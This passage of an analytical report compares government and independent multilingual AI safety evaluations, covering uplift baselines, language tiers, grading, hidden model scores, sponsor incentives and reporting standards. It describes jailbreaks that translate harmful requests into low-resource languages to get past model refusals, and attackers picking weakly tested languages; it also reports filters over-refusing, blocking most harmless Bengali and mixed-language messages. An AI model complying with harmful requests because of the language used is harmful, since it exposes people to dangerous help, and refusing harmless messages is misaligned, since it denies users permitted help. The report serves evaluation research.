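The Frontier Model Forum argues that testers should measure uplift for these subjects, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Counting refusals is not enough, because an answer may break a company's rules but give the user only information they could easily find elsewhere.

A model's uplift depends on what people can already find in their own language. Suppose that in English, 30% of novices complete a test task with a search engine alone, and 40% complete it when they also use the model. In a language with fewer online sources, the figures are 5% and 30%. The model is less capable in the second language, but its uplift there is 25 percentage points, compared with 10 in English. A test of ability alone would make the model look more dangerous in English.

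Much of this difference could disappear if the novices could machine-translate English sources, as a real attacker probably would. The Frontier Model Forum says the baseline should include the resources, expertise, time and tools that a person would otherwise have. It lists baselines for particular languages as future work, so testers do not yet have a standard way to make this comparison.

### Choosing languages, experts and graders

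The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may need to divide languages into three tiers. They would test the first tier fully and the second at a basic level. Low-resource languages in the third would get a minimum safety standard and targeted research. Developers would choose the first tier by number of speakers, diversity of language families and scripts, available resources and the presence of people likely to cause harm.

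This is a sensible use of a limited budget if the aim is to protect the most users. It works less well for security, because an attacker can pick a language that few people speak. The Forum recognises this and recommends covering more languages when testing resistance to attacks, but it does not say how many or what the minimum standard should be.

The need for qualified graders also limits testing. The Frontier Model Forum thinks tests of CBRN risks need people who know both the language and the technical subject. A fluent Korean speaker may not recognise a dangerous biological detail, and a biologist working from a translation may miss what the Korean text implies. The Forum also wants developers to check model judges separately in each language and culture before relying on them.

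The prompts and answers can contain dangerous information, which could leak through any translator, translation service or grading platform that handles it. Export control laws may also restrict who can see it. These are good reasons to keep such tests private, but outsiders then cannot check the translations the way Zhang and colleagues did for MultiJail. Keeping prompts private also does not fully prevent models from training on test material, because a model may already have learned the English original if the test is a translation of a published benchmark.

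A Frontier Model Forum brief recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, testing method and disagreement between graders, rather than relying on "a single aggregate score". Anthropic's general safety results, published two months later, still combine all seven languages. These results cover a wider range of harms than the brief, so combining them does not directly breach its advice, but the reasons for reporting results separately also apply to them.

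The best argument for publishing only combined results for all languages is that attackers could use separate results to choose a language. The Forum proposes common rules for publishing methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private, so it may intend some of the detailed reporting it recommends only for developers and governments. This caution seems justified for biological weapons. It is less convincing for ordinary harms such as fraud, because attackers can easily try different languages, while a hospital or school choosing a chatbot has no simple way to learn in which languages its safeguards are weak.

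### AILuminate beyond English

A shared benchmark could let customers compare developers without relying on each company's own tests. MLCommons has extended its AILuminate benchmark from English to French and Chinese. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the benchmark covers 12 areas of harm, includes tests that combine text and images, and will expand to Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

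With those additions, AILuminate would cover eight languages, none of them African. Three of the eight, Japanese, Tamil and Malay, are missing from Anthropic's tests. The governments' second joint exercise translated some of its AILuminate prompts into Kiswahili and Telugu, which are outside those eight.

AILuminate could not replace the private tests that the Frontier Model Forum wants. The Forum notes that existing multilingual benchmarks mostly cover subjects such as hate speech and child safety, include little on CBRN risks or advanced cyberattacks, and tend to rely on translation from English.

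### The September 2026 commitment

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, governments and companies recognised the need for better multilingual abilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultures, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

In September 2026, 60 organisations, including leading AI developers, government ministries and charitable funders, set a goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) describes four areas of work: shared language data, benchmarks to track progress, usable models and applications, and "reaching people safely".

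The fourth area covers privacy, consent and control over data. The benchmarks are meant to measure progress towards the language goal. Gibson mentions no plan to test whether models refuse harmful requests in the new languages or wrongly refuse harmless ones, although the announcement promises "safe, effective AI services".

Improving a model's language skills can make it more dangerous. The small Llama model described earlier often gave invalid answers to harmful Kiswahili prompts. If training on more Kiswahili made those answers fluent without teaching the model to refuse, its rate of unsafe answers would rise sharply. The signatories could detect this by running the same harmful and harmless prompts before and after each improvement and publishing the results for each language.

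## Government and independent evaluations compared

Government institutes found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. Welo Data, a company that sells language data, announced a gap of up to 25 percentage points, and a team at Stanford found models that were least safe in English. These evaluations differed in their sponsors and in almost every part of their design. The table compares six evaluations. A dash marks a detail that public accounts leave unclear.

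| | Governments' second exercise | Stanford study | XSafety | AI Forensics' Copilot test | Welo Data | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for it or runs it | Governments | University researchers | University and industry researchers | Non-profit | Seller of language data | The models' developer |
| Languages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 79 | 7 |
| Models and their age | 2 open models from 2024 | 16 models from 2024 and 2025 | 4 models current in 2023 | 1 live product, July 2024 | 10 unnamed models | 5 of its own, current in September 2026 |
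| Prompts per language | Up to 699 | 315 | 2,800 | 100 | About 266 | – |
| Runs per prompt | 1 | 10 | – | 2 | – | – |
| Who grades | People, compared with a model judge | Model judge; people checked 300 answers | Model judge; people checked some categories | Researchers, using a fixed block message | Automated grader | – |
| Scores tied to named models | No, though both names are public | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but not by language |
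| Prompts and answers public | Prompts and some sample answers | Prompts, data and code | Prompts | – | No | No |
| Time from test to full report | About 4 months after first results | At most 5 months | At most 3 months | – | No public full report | Published with the model |

For the two academic studies, the last row shows the time from the newest model's release to the paper's publication, so the delay between testing that model and publishing was shorter. The governments published their first results on 10 February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and the full report in June. By June, Google had released Gemma 3, the successor to one of the two models tested.

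### Language coverage

Most safety research still does not address language. Yong and colleagues found that the gap between English-only papers and papers on other languages grew between 2020 and 2024. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, also found a clear lack of non-English material. According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, 78.5% of its datasets are only in English.

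Krasnodębska and colleagues' review extends beyond English, but most of its 111 languages appear in very few datasets. Indo-European languages appear in 84.6% of the datasets, while fewer than 11% include a Dravidian language such as Telugu or Tamil. Only 7.7%, apparently three datasets, include any language from the group with almost no digital text.

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the search for their review in May 2025, so the review misses the newest tests. They write that they left out papers on a single language, but ten of their datasets cover only one.

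Only eight of the 37 benchmarks in the review by Mustafa and Wu are entirely native, and seven of those test safety. Two are entirely translated from English and two are entirely synthetic. Nine of the ten benchmarks that test general ability focus mainly on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 that test safety do. Researchers can therefore collect native material in these languages, but safety researchers have been slower to do so.

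The counts of native material are approximate. A second reviewer rescored 12 of the benchmarks, and the two reviewers agreed poorly on how native the data were (kappa = 0.21). Mustafa and Wu also score MultiJail as partly native, although its prompts are translations.

African languages remain among the least tested. Lemofouet and colleagues report that they have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions. The governments' second exercise included Kiswahili, which MultiJail had already covered two years earlier.

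Government-sponsored evaluations don't generally seem to cover a wider range of languages than independent ones. The ten languages in the governments' exercise come from seven language families, while MultiJail's ten come from eight and XSafety's ten from four. An independent study, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested five models in all 24 official languages of the European Union. The EU took part in the governments' exercise, but that exercise covered only two of those languages, English and French.

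### Native speakers and legal knowledge

Human grading is the best feature of the governments' exercise. If the eight languages other than Cantonese and Farsi all had the full set of prompts, annotators graded about 12,000 answers. In the Stanford study, two evaluators graded 300 of about 1.9 million answers. With so many more answers, the Stanford team could measure random variation much better, but the governments' annotators were more likely to notice an unsafe detail that a model judge would accept.

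But independent teams also work with native speakers. Mustafa and Wu describe AraSafe, for which 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries wrote 12,000 prompts, and BengaliMoralBench, for which 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items. Native speakers can still be an unrepresentative sample. About two-thirds of AraSafe's contributors came from one country, so its prompts may poorly represent harmful requests in Moroccan or Gulf Arabic.

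Government evaluations do not always include local institutions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that the joint exercises tested Telugu and Hindi although India has no institute in the network. For most risk categories in the third exercise, model judges disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Government institutes benefit from legal knowledge, as when Canada's institute noticed that *The Waste Land* was out of copyright there. An academic team could get the same information from a Canadian lawyer, and the BabelSafe team had lawyers check the rules it extracted from government documents. Governments mainly add the means to bring such experts together.

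Independent groups with enough funding can do much of this without a government. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt the text of RTP-LX, the 28-language set of toxic prompts. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions and a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets.

Government and independent work also overlap. Australia's contribution to the joint exercise drew on researchers at a university and at organisations such as the Gradient Institute. Mustafa and Wu credit government investment with supporting Singapore's benchmarks of mixed-language text, which are among the best they reviewed.

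### Hidden scores

Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but report their scores under the labels Model A and Model B. They explain that the exercise was mainly meant to improve test methods. A public ranking might well have distracted from that goal.

Hiding the models' names makes the results much less useful. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, but a Kenyan company choosing between them cannot tell which did better. One model officially supports several of the tested languages, including Japanese and Korean, while the other supports only English. If the models were named, readers could check whether official support goes together with better safety.

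There is some doubt about which models the institutes tested. Vij and colleagues write that Gemma 2 and Mistral Large both have 20–30 billion parameters. This fits Gemma 2, but the downloadable versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion.

The secrecy gives the developers little protection. The prompts are public and anyone can download both models, so an outside team could rerun the test and probably work out which model is which.

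Governments have named models in other evaluations. The UK–US study of hacking ability published a score for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, whereas the joint exercise did not disclose whether a French or an American model was less safe. This difference is not enough to show national interest, because the two tests had different purposes and two cases cannot establish a pattern. Welo Data also withheld the names of the models it tested, so the practice is not limited to governments.

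### Control over the tests

One institute did most of the testing in each joint exercise, so the results are less independent than they can appear. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined every member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. In the second exercise, Singapore used its own software and wrote the annotation guide, while Australia and Japan each repeated the test in one language.

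There is no record of Kenya or Canada running models in any of the exercises. Singapore ran the tests and supplied the grading rules even for the tasks that Kenya wrote for the third exercise. The public record doesn't show whether Kenya wanted to run the models itself, and Canada may have preferred to specialise in language work. Still, if Singapore's software had introduced an error into the Kiswahili results, Kenya's annotators would have had little chance of finding it.

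University teams normally run their own tests, but they depend on companies for access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators mostly have the same access as the public and rely on developers' goodwill. Many also use free credits from AI or cloud companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that no credit programme renewed automatically and that none of the commercial ones disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish.

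Uhura, a benchmark of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, shows how close the ties between evaluators and developers can be. OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tested, provided free credits and employed several of the authors. This does not mean that anyone softened the results, but a team that needs new credits for its next project has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is testing.

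The governments' second exercise avoided this problem by using models that anyone can download. An academic team could do the same, but such a test leaves out the closed models that most people use.

### What sponsors stand to gain

Sellers of language data, such as Welo Data, benefit when evaluations find alarming gaps between languages, and companies that make filters benefit from high scores. Developers want their models to look safe. Most academics have no product to sell, but a striking gap, or a reversed one, is probably easier to publish than a finding that language makes little difference.

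Governments have an interest in what counts as harmful. The second exercise had as many prompts on intellectual property as on violent crime. If the overall score weights every prompt equally, helping someone pirate software lowers the score as much as helping someone commit an assault. That weighting is a political choice as well as a technical one, and countries with large software and publishing industries may be comfortable with it. China's rules on political speech are a much more serious example of a government's interests affecting what counts as harmful.

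Independent researchers cannot avoid such choices by leaving out political questions. According to Mustafa and Wu, SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark, dropped a category called "Sensitive Topics" because the right answers to political questions differed between the two languages. This made the remaining results easier to compare, but it meant SafetyBench could not measure how models handle those questions.

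Who sets the categories also affects which countries' problems get tested. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes three multilingual safety projects with African participants, only one of which introduced risks defined in an African context. In that project, Kenya's fraud and phishing tasks were added to an exercise whose general categories and scoring came from elsewhere.

An evaluator's incentive to report a particular result is a reason to check that result, but it is not evidence that the result is false. Welo Data may be right about low-resource African languages, but it has published too little for outsiders to check. Anyone who suspects that the Stanford team exaggerated the reversal can download the study's data and check.

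### Why the headline gaps differ

Part of the disagreement comes from describing gaps of similar size in different terms. In the early MultiJail results, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was 17 times as high in other languages as in English, which sounds alarming, but the difference was only 9.6 percentage points. Vij and colleagues later described safeguards outside English as lagging "slightly", although some languages were around 10–15% below English.

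Results also depend on which languages are tested. Welo Data's figure of 25 points is the extreme among 78 languages, so it should be larger than an average over nine. Even among languages used in the same country, a filter can work fairly well in one and hardly work in another. On RabakBench, a test for Singapore that Mustafa and Wu discuss, the WildGuard filter had an F1 of 78.9% in Singlish and 2.3% in Tamil.

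The mix of models tested can reverse a study's overall result. Zhang and colleagues found that English was the least safe language overall, but 16 of their 61 configurations were Grok models, all of which were least safe in English. With more GPT configurations and half as many Grok ones, the overall result might have been different. The Grok models would still have been least safe in English, however many other models were tested.

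The age of the models also matters. The reversal appeared only in newer models, and a change of prompts cannot explain this because the Stanford team used MultiJail, as Deng and colleagues did. However, the two teams used different graders and settings, so the comparison is not perfect.

Attack strength has a large effect on test results even within one language. FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark with culturally specific and deliberately tricky prompts, had an attack success rate of 53% on ChatGPT. Mustafa and Wu contrast this with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. A test will find no gap between languages if its prompts are so easy that a model refuses them in every language, or if its attack nearly always works. Gaps show up best with attacks of medium strength, where a small weakness can change the outcome.

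Two academic tests of GPT-4 from 2023 show how much these choices can matter. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which 79% of harmful requests succeeded when translated into low-resource languages, counting a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages. The rate on MultiJail, counted in a similar way, was 27%. Since both tests used GPT-4, the difference probably comes from the prompts and the choice of languages.

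Whether an evaluation finds a gap between languages can depend on how it defines a good answer, even when each definition is reasonable. Suppose a model answers 100 harmful prompts in English and 100 in Telugu. It gives 10 unsafe answers in each language, but 15 of its other Telugu answers are gibberish. The attack success rate is 10% in both languages. The governments' acceptability rate, which also requires an answer to be relevant, is 90% in English and 75% in Telugu.

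Grading errors can also create or hide a gap. The governments' model judge would have done this in Japanese if people had not checked its grades.

Both government and independent evaluators have made each of these choices. Academics have reported large safety gaps between English and other languages, small gaps, and reversals in which English did worse. Governments also found that English did worse than some other languages on privacy. Two government institutes, in Singapore and South Korea, got very different results from the same agent scenarios because their set-ups differed.

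The size of a reported gap therefore depends mainly on the evaluation's design. The sponsor has more influence on whether the evaluation can afford human graders, which harms it tests and how much outsiders can check. But sponsors also choose the design. For example, a company that wants an alarming number can test many languages and publicise the worst result without falsifying anything.

### Reporting standards

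AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including enough access and time, and freedom to choose methods and present results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* compared eight evaluations involving African evaluators with this standard and found that none documented all of its conditions for the African participants. According to the same paper, few academic evaluations anywhere would pass, so failing AEF-1 does not indicate unusually poor work.

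A test could meet AEF-1 even if its results were published as one average for ten languages. Mustafa and Wu want benchmarks to report each language separately and to include native material, locally relevant harms, dialects and mixed language. They also want testers to measure how often harmless messages are blocked and to test under realistic conditions.

Benchmarks do fairly well at reporting results separately by language, the criterion with the highest average score in Mustafa and Wu's review (1.44 out of 2 for safety benchmarks). They do much worse at testing harmless messages, as only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically. In one of the five, CSRT, a type of filter that flags unusual text blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali messages and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones. A test with only harmful prompts would have made this filter look excellent. The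 governments' second exercise included a few harmless prompts, but it assessed overcaution mainly by describing the answers.

Yong and colleagues argue for reporting a model's worst results as well as its average. Because the worst result is partly due to chance, the report should also include a margin of error or, preferably, the results of a second run in the language where it occurred.

A continuing government programme has an advantage over a single academic paper because it can correct its mistakes. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the third exercise applied lessons from the second by adding a second model judge and recording more detail about the quality of answers. The participants also machine-translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task to see whether this changed the grading.

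Some improvements would take very little work. Vij and colleagues could identify models A and B and give their exact versions. Anthropic could publish the seven separate rates behind its combined figure, and Welo Data could name its models. Ten runs per prompt and two human graders per language are much more expensive, so there is a stronger case for sharing that work. If the government institutes released all their answers with the human grades, academics could test new model judges in ten languages without hiring annotators.
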